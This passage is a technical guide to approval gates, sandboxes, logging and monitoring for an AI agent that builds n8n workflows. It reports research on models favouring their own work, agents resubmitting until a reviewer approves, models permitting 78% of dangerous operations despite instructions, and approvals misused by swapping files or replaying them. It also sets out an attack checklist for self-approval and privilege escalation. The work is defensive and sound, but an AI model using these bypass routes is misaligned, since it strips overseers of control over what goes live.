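The clearest case is an agent that reviews its work in the same conversation where it did the work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten models rated the same actions in different settings. Models judged an action safer when it appeared as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when a user presented it in a new one. In one test, a model was five times more likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction if the code appeared as its own earlier turn. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently, but starting each review in a new session is an easy precaution.

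A new session doesn't remove errors that the two agents share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that using a model from another family lowers the correlation between errors but leaves a shared blind spot.

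Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and pieces of code that one model had written. Two reviews by that model, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%, which still left more than four errors in ten undetected. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from a more capable reviewer rather than from combining different models.

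Who controls the reviewing agent matters at least as much as which model it uses. If the building agent starts the reviewer, writes its instructions or decides which verdict to pass on, it is approving its own work. Likewise, if Lena instructs both agents, their agreement doesn't replace the approval that the gate requires from someone other than her.

An agent can also get a faulty workflow approved by resubmitting it. Suppose an AI reviewer wrongly approves a faulty workflow 17% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one approval in five attempts is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61%. The gate should therefore start the reviewer itself, with instructions that the agent can't change, and send the workflow to a person after a few refusals. Claude Code stops and turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

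### Leaving people out of low-risk activations

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that routine human review of agents' code has become a formality because the code looks right, the tests pass, and reading it properly takes too much effort. It proposes that an independent agent review the code instead, and that people step in only when that agent is uncertain or the change exceeds a set level of risk. Steve Tidwell, a threat-management director in the aerospace industry, similarly says in Security Management's *The Authority Gap* that people should audit the rules that govern agents rather than each transaction.

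The argument is strong for workflows like the canteen menu. Reviewing 30 such activations a month would be a far greater burden than the faults it prevents, and would get Omar used to approving without looking. The decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that it might even weaken his reviews of payment workflows.

However, several harmless workflows can combine into a dangerous one. A workflow that copies names from a staff form into a table looks trivial until the refund workflow uses that table as its list of exemptions. People can also lose the ability to judge workflows. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of automation erodes the critical skills that overseers need. An employee who never looks at simple workflows may be less able to understand a complicated one, though clicking through 30 menus a month would not teach them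 much either.

Standing rules help only if people are willing to choose "always" or "never", and they may avoid doing so. One group in Yan's study could set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excess actions the system showed them. They blocked less than participants who decided on every action without rules.

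The retailer can reasonably let an activation go ahead without a person if the gate can verify four conditions:

- The workflow has no credential that can move money or change customer data.
- It writes to nothing that another workflow reads.
- Its messages go only to employees.
- Switching it off and restoring the previous version would undo any damage that matters.

An AI reviewer should still check a workflow that goes live without a person's approval, and an employee should be its named owner. Omar could read three of the 30 each month after they go live, which would take half an hour and might reveal that the gate had checked a condition incorrectly. The gate has to check the conditions again for every new version. If the agent changes the canteen workflow's recipients from the staff list to the customer list, that version needs a person's approval.

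## Testing that the separation holds

An administrator can set every role and rule as intended and still leave the refund agent a way to activate its own workflow. Before relying on the separation, the retailer should try to break it using the agent's own credentials. Rereading the design is a poor substitute. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a similar system and found four defects that a design review had missed.

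### Jing's benchmark

Jing's system sits between an AI agent and a Windows computer and divides the work among four roles. A planner drafts an action, such as deleting a file. A policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor checks the approval again and performs the action, and an auditor regularly reviews the log for anything unresolved. The first three roles resemble the retailer's agent, approval gate and executor, but Jing's gate decides on individual commands rather than activations.

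The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to misuse an approval, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. Jing fixed the cases before testing any version, then ran them on eight variants of the system. Five of the disguised attacks could never have run on the computer, so the attack figures cover the other 117. These are the results for five of the variants:

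| Variant | Attacks permitted, out of 117 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 115 | 98.3% |
| A gate that checks the text of each command | 51 | 43.6% |
| The full policy layer | 36 | 30.8% |
| The same, with a check that the approved file hasn't changed | 36 | 30.8% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

Together the controls stopped 106 attacks. The policy layer stopped 79, and the sandbox, which limits what a program can change whatever the gate has decided, stopped the other 27. This split depends on the order in which Jing added the layers, since the sandbox would probably have stopped some of the 79 too. Still, the sandbox stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the policy layer. Even a careful gate shouldn't be the only barrier, and the retailer's equivalent of the sandbox is keeping the live system and the real payment key out of the agent's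 reach.

The file check made no difference to the disguised attacks because it addresses approval misuse. It raised the share of that misuse that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

The complete system also wrongly refused 6 of the 54 normal tasks, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 22%. The gate allowed all six, but the sandbox blocked them because its list of permitted folders was shorter than the gate's. The retailer would have the same problem if its gate approved a workflow for a project that the executor's account can't reach.

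The sandbox figures are partly modelled. Jing first predicted the sandbox's decisions from a description of its behaviour, then ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) succeeded, which is very close to the predicted 7.7%, but none of those five had been predicted to succeed. The model also misclassified some file reads as writes, which put the rate of wrong refusals at 20.4% until Jing corrected it.

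All these results come from one implementation on one computer. Jing both built the system and chose the attacks, so the tests may miss attacks that someone else would think of. The benchmark is good evidence that such controls help a great deal, but the retailer's own gate may let through more or less than 7.7%.

### Relying on instructions alone

Jing also tested whether telling a model to seek approval would be enough. Jing instructed Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each model decide on 150 of the cases five times. The models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations (349 of 447 usable answers).

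That count is harsh because Jing treated an operation as permitted even if the model asked for confirmation, assuming that an agent working alone could answer its own question. GPT-6 Astra permitted 100% of the dangerous operations by this measure, although it asked for confirmation in about a third of all its decisions. If a person answered those questions, the rate would be lower than 78.1%.

The models' inconsistency is harder to dismiss, because even with the randomness setting at zero, repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. A retailer that asks its agent to try publishing a workflow and sees it decline has learned little, since the agent might try it the next time. It is better to have a script make the call with the agent's credentials, because the result then depends on the permissions and not on how the model responds.

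### Four defects that appeared only in use

The most serious defect was that an approval covered the stated intent but not the file, so someone could get a harmless file approved, replace it and run the replacement. Jing placed a decoy file on the computer and tried seven versions of this attack, two of which deleted the decoy. After Jing tied each approval to the exact contents of the approved file, none of the seven ran.

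The second defect was that approvals didn't expire after use. This didn't show in the results at first, because the log showed an ordinary approval and the case looked like another pass. Jing found it by resubmitting a used approval. The system had blocked only 77.8% of such attempts, and it blocked all of them after approvals were limited to a single use.

A third defect made the system look safer than it was. A programming mistake caused two kinds of request to crash every time, and the system turned each crash into a refusal. The refusal count would have looked good even though those functions didn't work at all. The fourth defect was that the log lost entries when several programs wrote to it at once.

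### An acceptance test for the refund agent

The retailer can run the following test on a staging copy that has the same roles and rules as production but uses a test payment account. The test assumes the agent has its own n8n account and can send activation requests to the gate. In attempts 8 to 10, a colleague breaks something first.

| Attempt with the agent's credentials | Expected result | What a failure reveals |
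|---|---|---|
| 1. Call `publish_workflow` on a valid draft, once with a version identifier and once without. | n8n refuses both calls. | The agent's role or key includes the right to activate. |
| 2. Run the live refund workflow with `execute_workflow` in production mode and an invented request for 150 euros. | n8n refuses, and no payment appears in the test account. | The agent can pay refunds without activating anything. |
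| 3. Add an invented customer to the table of exemptions from the 200-euro limit. | n8n refuses. | The agent can change what an approved workflow does. |
| 4. Add `workflow:publish` to the agent's own role. | n8n refuses. | The agent can undo the separation by itself. |
| 5. Approve its own request by calling the gate directly, without using the review screen. | The gate refuses. | Only the screen prevents self-approval. |
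| 6. Get a version approved, then request activation of a copy with a limit of 2,000 euros. | The gate refuses because the contents differ. | Approvals cover the workflow's name or description but not its contents. |
| 7. Activate an approved version, have an employee stop it, then request activation again with the same approval and a new ticket. | The gate refuses because someone has used the approval. | One approval can activate the workflow any number of times. |
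| 8. Make a valid request after a colleague has removed the gate's policy file. | The gate refuses and alerts an employee. | A gate without rules allows everything. |
| 9. Make a valid request while a colleague blocks the connection to the ticket system. | The gate refuses and records the ticket check as "unknown". | The gate treats silence as consent or relies on an old copy. |
| 10. Make a valid request while the audit log can't accept entries. | The gate refuses and alerts an employee. | Workflows can go live without leaving a record. |
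| 11. Make a valid request with everything working. | The version goes live. | The gate blocks legitimate work, so its other refusals prove little. |

Each attempt should contain only one fault. The gate refuses if any check fails, so it would refuse a reused approval with an expired ticket even if it never checked the approval. The team should compare the reason for each refusal with the expected one. Platforms can also refuse for reasons unrelated to permission. For example, an agent that gets monday.com's validation error for an incomplete draft may still have the right to publish. To rule this out in attempt 1, an employee with the publisher role can publish the same draft afterwards.

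Attempt 5 bypasses the screen because the ban on self-approval must hold in the programming interface. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for controlling which documents AI agents may use, enforces its own ban there.

Testing on staging also limits the damage from a failed test. In one of Jing's runs without the sandbox, two attacks reached the real installation and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored. But roles can differ between installations, so the team should then repeat the first four attempts in production, using a workflow that does nothing and a dummy table.

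The team can add harder tests later. *ZeroGate* (2026), which describes another gate for agents' actions, started eight processes at once to see whether they could use the same approval more than once. It also tested a crash just after the system had saved a decision. The retailer could similarly stop its executor between publishing a workflow and recording the result. For other ideas, OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* lists 191 testable requirements, with chapters on agents, MCP and logging. (OWASP is a non-profit organisation for software security.)

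The team should rerun the whole test after every platform upgrade and every change to the roles or the gate. The test can also stop working. After a change to Jing's system, one of the deliberate faults no longer took effect, and the measured rate of safe refusals fell from 87.5% to 81.2% for reasons unrelated to the system. In attempt 8, the team should therefore check that it has removed the file the gate actually reads.

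### Failing closed

Attempts 8 to 10 test whether the gate fails closed, meaning that it treats an unknown result as a refusal. A gate that fails open lets the request through. Programmers can accidentally build one that fails open, for example by writing code that allows any request it finds no rule against. If the policy file is missing, that code allows everything. Even Jing's system, which was designed to fail closed, did so in only 87.5% of the fault cases.

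A commercial product may fail open by default. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) studied Oathpost, a system that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run. If Oathpost doesn't answer, its client software can be set either to refuse the call or to let it run and leave a marker. The default is to let it run, even for roles that are supposed to enforce a policy. An administrator who wrote strict rules but left this setting alone would have a gate that stopped blocking calls during an outage.

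Shaw tested the strict setting by repeatedly stopping, freezing or slowing the database and other components while sending 155,946 requests. Oathpost refused 29,166 of them, and no decision reached a client without a log entry. In a separate test with three of the faults, no call under the strict setting ran without a recorded permission.

Saving every decision before answering limited one customer to about 58 decisions a second on Shaw's laptop. That could matter for a gate that checks every tool call, but a retailer with 60 activations a month would not notice. The refusals during an outage are a bigger problem, so the gate should refuse only activations and always allow a workflow to be stopped.

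### What to record for each activation

FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* reproduces the current NIST controls on logging. (FedRAMP is the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies.) Control AU-3 requires a record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and who or what was involved. For the refund workflow, that could become:

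| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and outcome | Activation allowed, or refused with the check that failed |
| Times | Request, approval, decision and publication, all in Coordinated Universal Time |
| Place | The production installation, the live project and the workflow's identifier |
| Request | The agent's account, Lena's name and her original instruction |
| Approval | Omar's name, his role at the time and the brief he saw |
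| Version | The identifier and digest that Omar approved, and those that were live afterwards |
| Ticket | Its number and the status that the gate read |
| Rule | The digest of the policy file in force |
| Execution | The executor's account and n8n's reply |

The record connects Lena's request to the version that went live. A draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, similarly argues that audits of agents must link intent, delegation, authorisation and execution.

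The platform's own log is unlikely to contain all of this. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between logging an action and logging enough detail to reconstruct it. For an MCP tool call, n8n's *Stream logs to external systems* lists fields for the tool, the workflow, the user and whether the call succeeded, but not for the workflow's version. An investigator could see that someone had called `publish_workflow` on the refund workflow, but not whether the limit in that version was 200 or 2,000 euros. The gate and the executor should therefore write their own record.

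*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging much more, including an agent's reasoning and the plans it rejected. That would help an investigator find out why the agent misread the refund policy. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that such a log may contain personal data and becomes a valuable target. The refund agent's session logs could include customers' names and complaints. The retailer can store these logs separately, let fewer people read them, delete them sooner, and put only a reference to them in the activation record.

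### Testing whether the log is complete

In Jing's main benchmark, which ran one case at a time, the log was complete for the three most advanced variants. Jing then let several programs write to the log at once. Two programs lost 9.66% of the entries, four lost 21.93% and eight lost 31.32%. Some of the surviving lines were damaged, and the software skipped them without warning. When Jing made the programs take turns, they lost nothing, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

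The retailer's gate and executor might both write to one file, so this could happen with only two programs. n8n warns of the same problem in its event log, where processes sharing a file can corrupt it and lose events.

A hash chain, a common protection for logs, can't detect the loss of the newest entries. Each entry contains a digest calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's digest, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. But if the newest entries disappear, the shorter chain that remains still passes the check. Shaw demonstrated this by setting a database to confirm entries before they were safely on disk. Over five crashes, the database lost seven decisions that clients had already received, and every chain still passed.

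An agent's own log is weaker still, because a hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

Testing whether the log is complete requires a second list to compare it with. The team can send the gate 200 numbered requests from eight programs at once, restart the gate partway through, and have each sender save the answers it receives. Every answer should then have exactly one matching entry in the log. This is a small version of Shaw's method. The team should repeat the comparison on a copy of the log with a few entries deleted, to check that it detects the missing entries.

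The opposite error is to read a log entry as proof that something happened. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests received no answer but still had a recorded decision. The retailer's log should therefore have one entry when the gate allows an activation and another when the executor confirms that it happened. If the second entry is missing, an employee has to look up which version is live.

### What to watch once the agent is at work

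The retailer should count refused activations by reason. Several refusals for changed contents may mean that the agent keeps editing after approval, while a run of "unknown" results suggests an unreliable connection. The retailer should count attempts to bypass the gate separately. Since version 2.34.0, n8n can report each MCP tool call and whether it failed, so an administrator can set an alert for any call to `publish_workflow` from the agent's account. One failed call may be a harmless misunderstanding, but a successful one means that the separation has failed. If the gate refuses nothing for months, either everyone is following the rules or the gate has stopped checking, and the retailer can repeat the acceptance test to find out which.

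A person has to count **wrongly refused activations**, because someone must judge whether the gate should have allowed each request. An employee could review all the refusals once a month and divide the number of mistaken ones by the number of legitimate requests. If the retailer had the same rate as Jing's system, the gate would wrongly refuse about 7 of 60 legitimate activations a month, enough to make employees look for a way around it. The remedy is usually to find the two settings that disagree, as in Jing's case, rather than to loosen the rule.

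**Emergency overrides.** The retailer should track the number of emergency activations, how many responded to a real incident, and how many were reviewed the next working day. It should also check each use of the sealed publishing account against the emergency tickets and explain any use without a ticket, even if the workflow was harmless.

The number of **live versions with no matching approval** should be zero for every workflow that requires approval. It is the most important of the four because it can reveal a failure of any control. A higher count might come from a stolen key, an administrator who clicked "Publish", or a Git update that activated more than anyone intended.

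A small program with a read-only key can make the comparison every night. On n8n, it would list the live workflows, use `get_workflow_details` to read the `activeVersionId` of each, and look for an approval of that version. It should also compare digests, since the settings can change separately. The search tool returns at most 200 workflows, so a company with more has to search project by project.

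n8n can also send an event whenever someone activates a workflow, which allows an alert within moments. This feature requires an Enterprise plan, and n8n temporarily stops sending events to a receiving system after repeated failures. The nightly comparison doesn't depend on those events, because it reads what is actually live. If it finds an unapproved version of the refund workflow, an employee should stop the workflow first and investigate afterwards.
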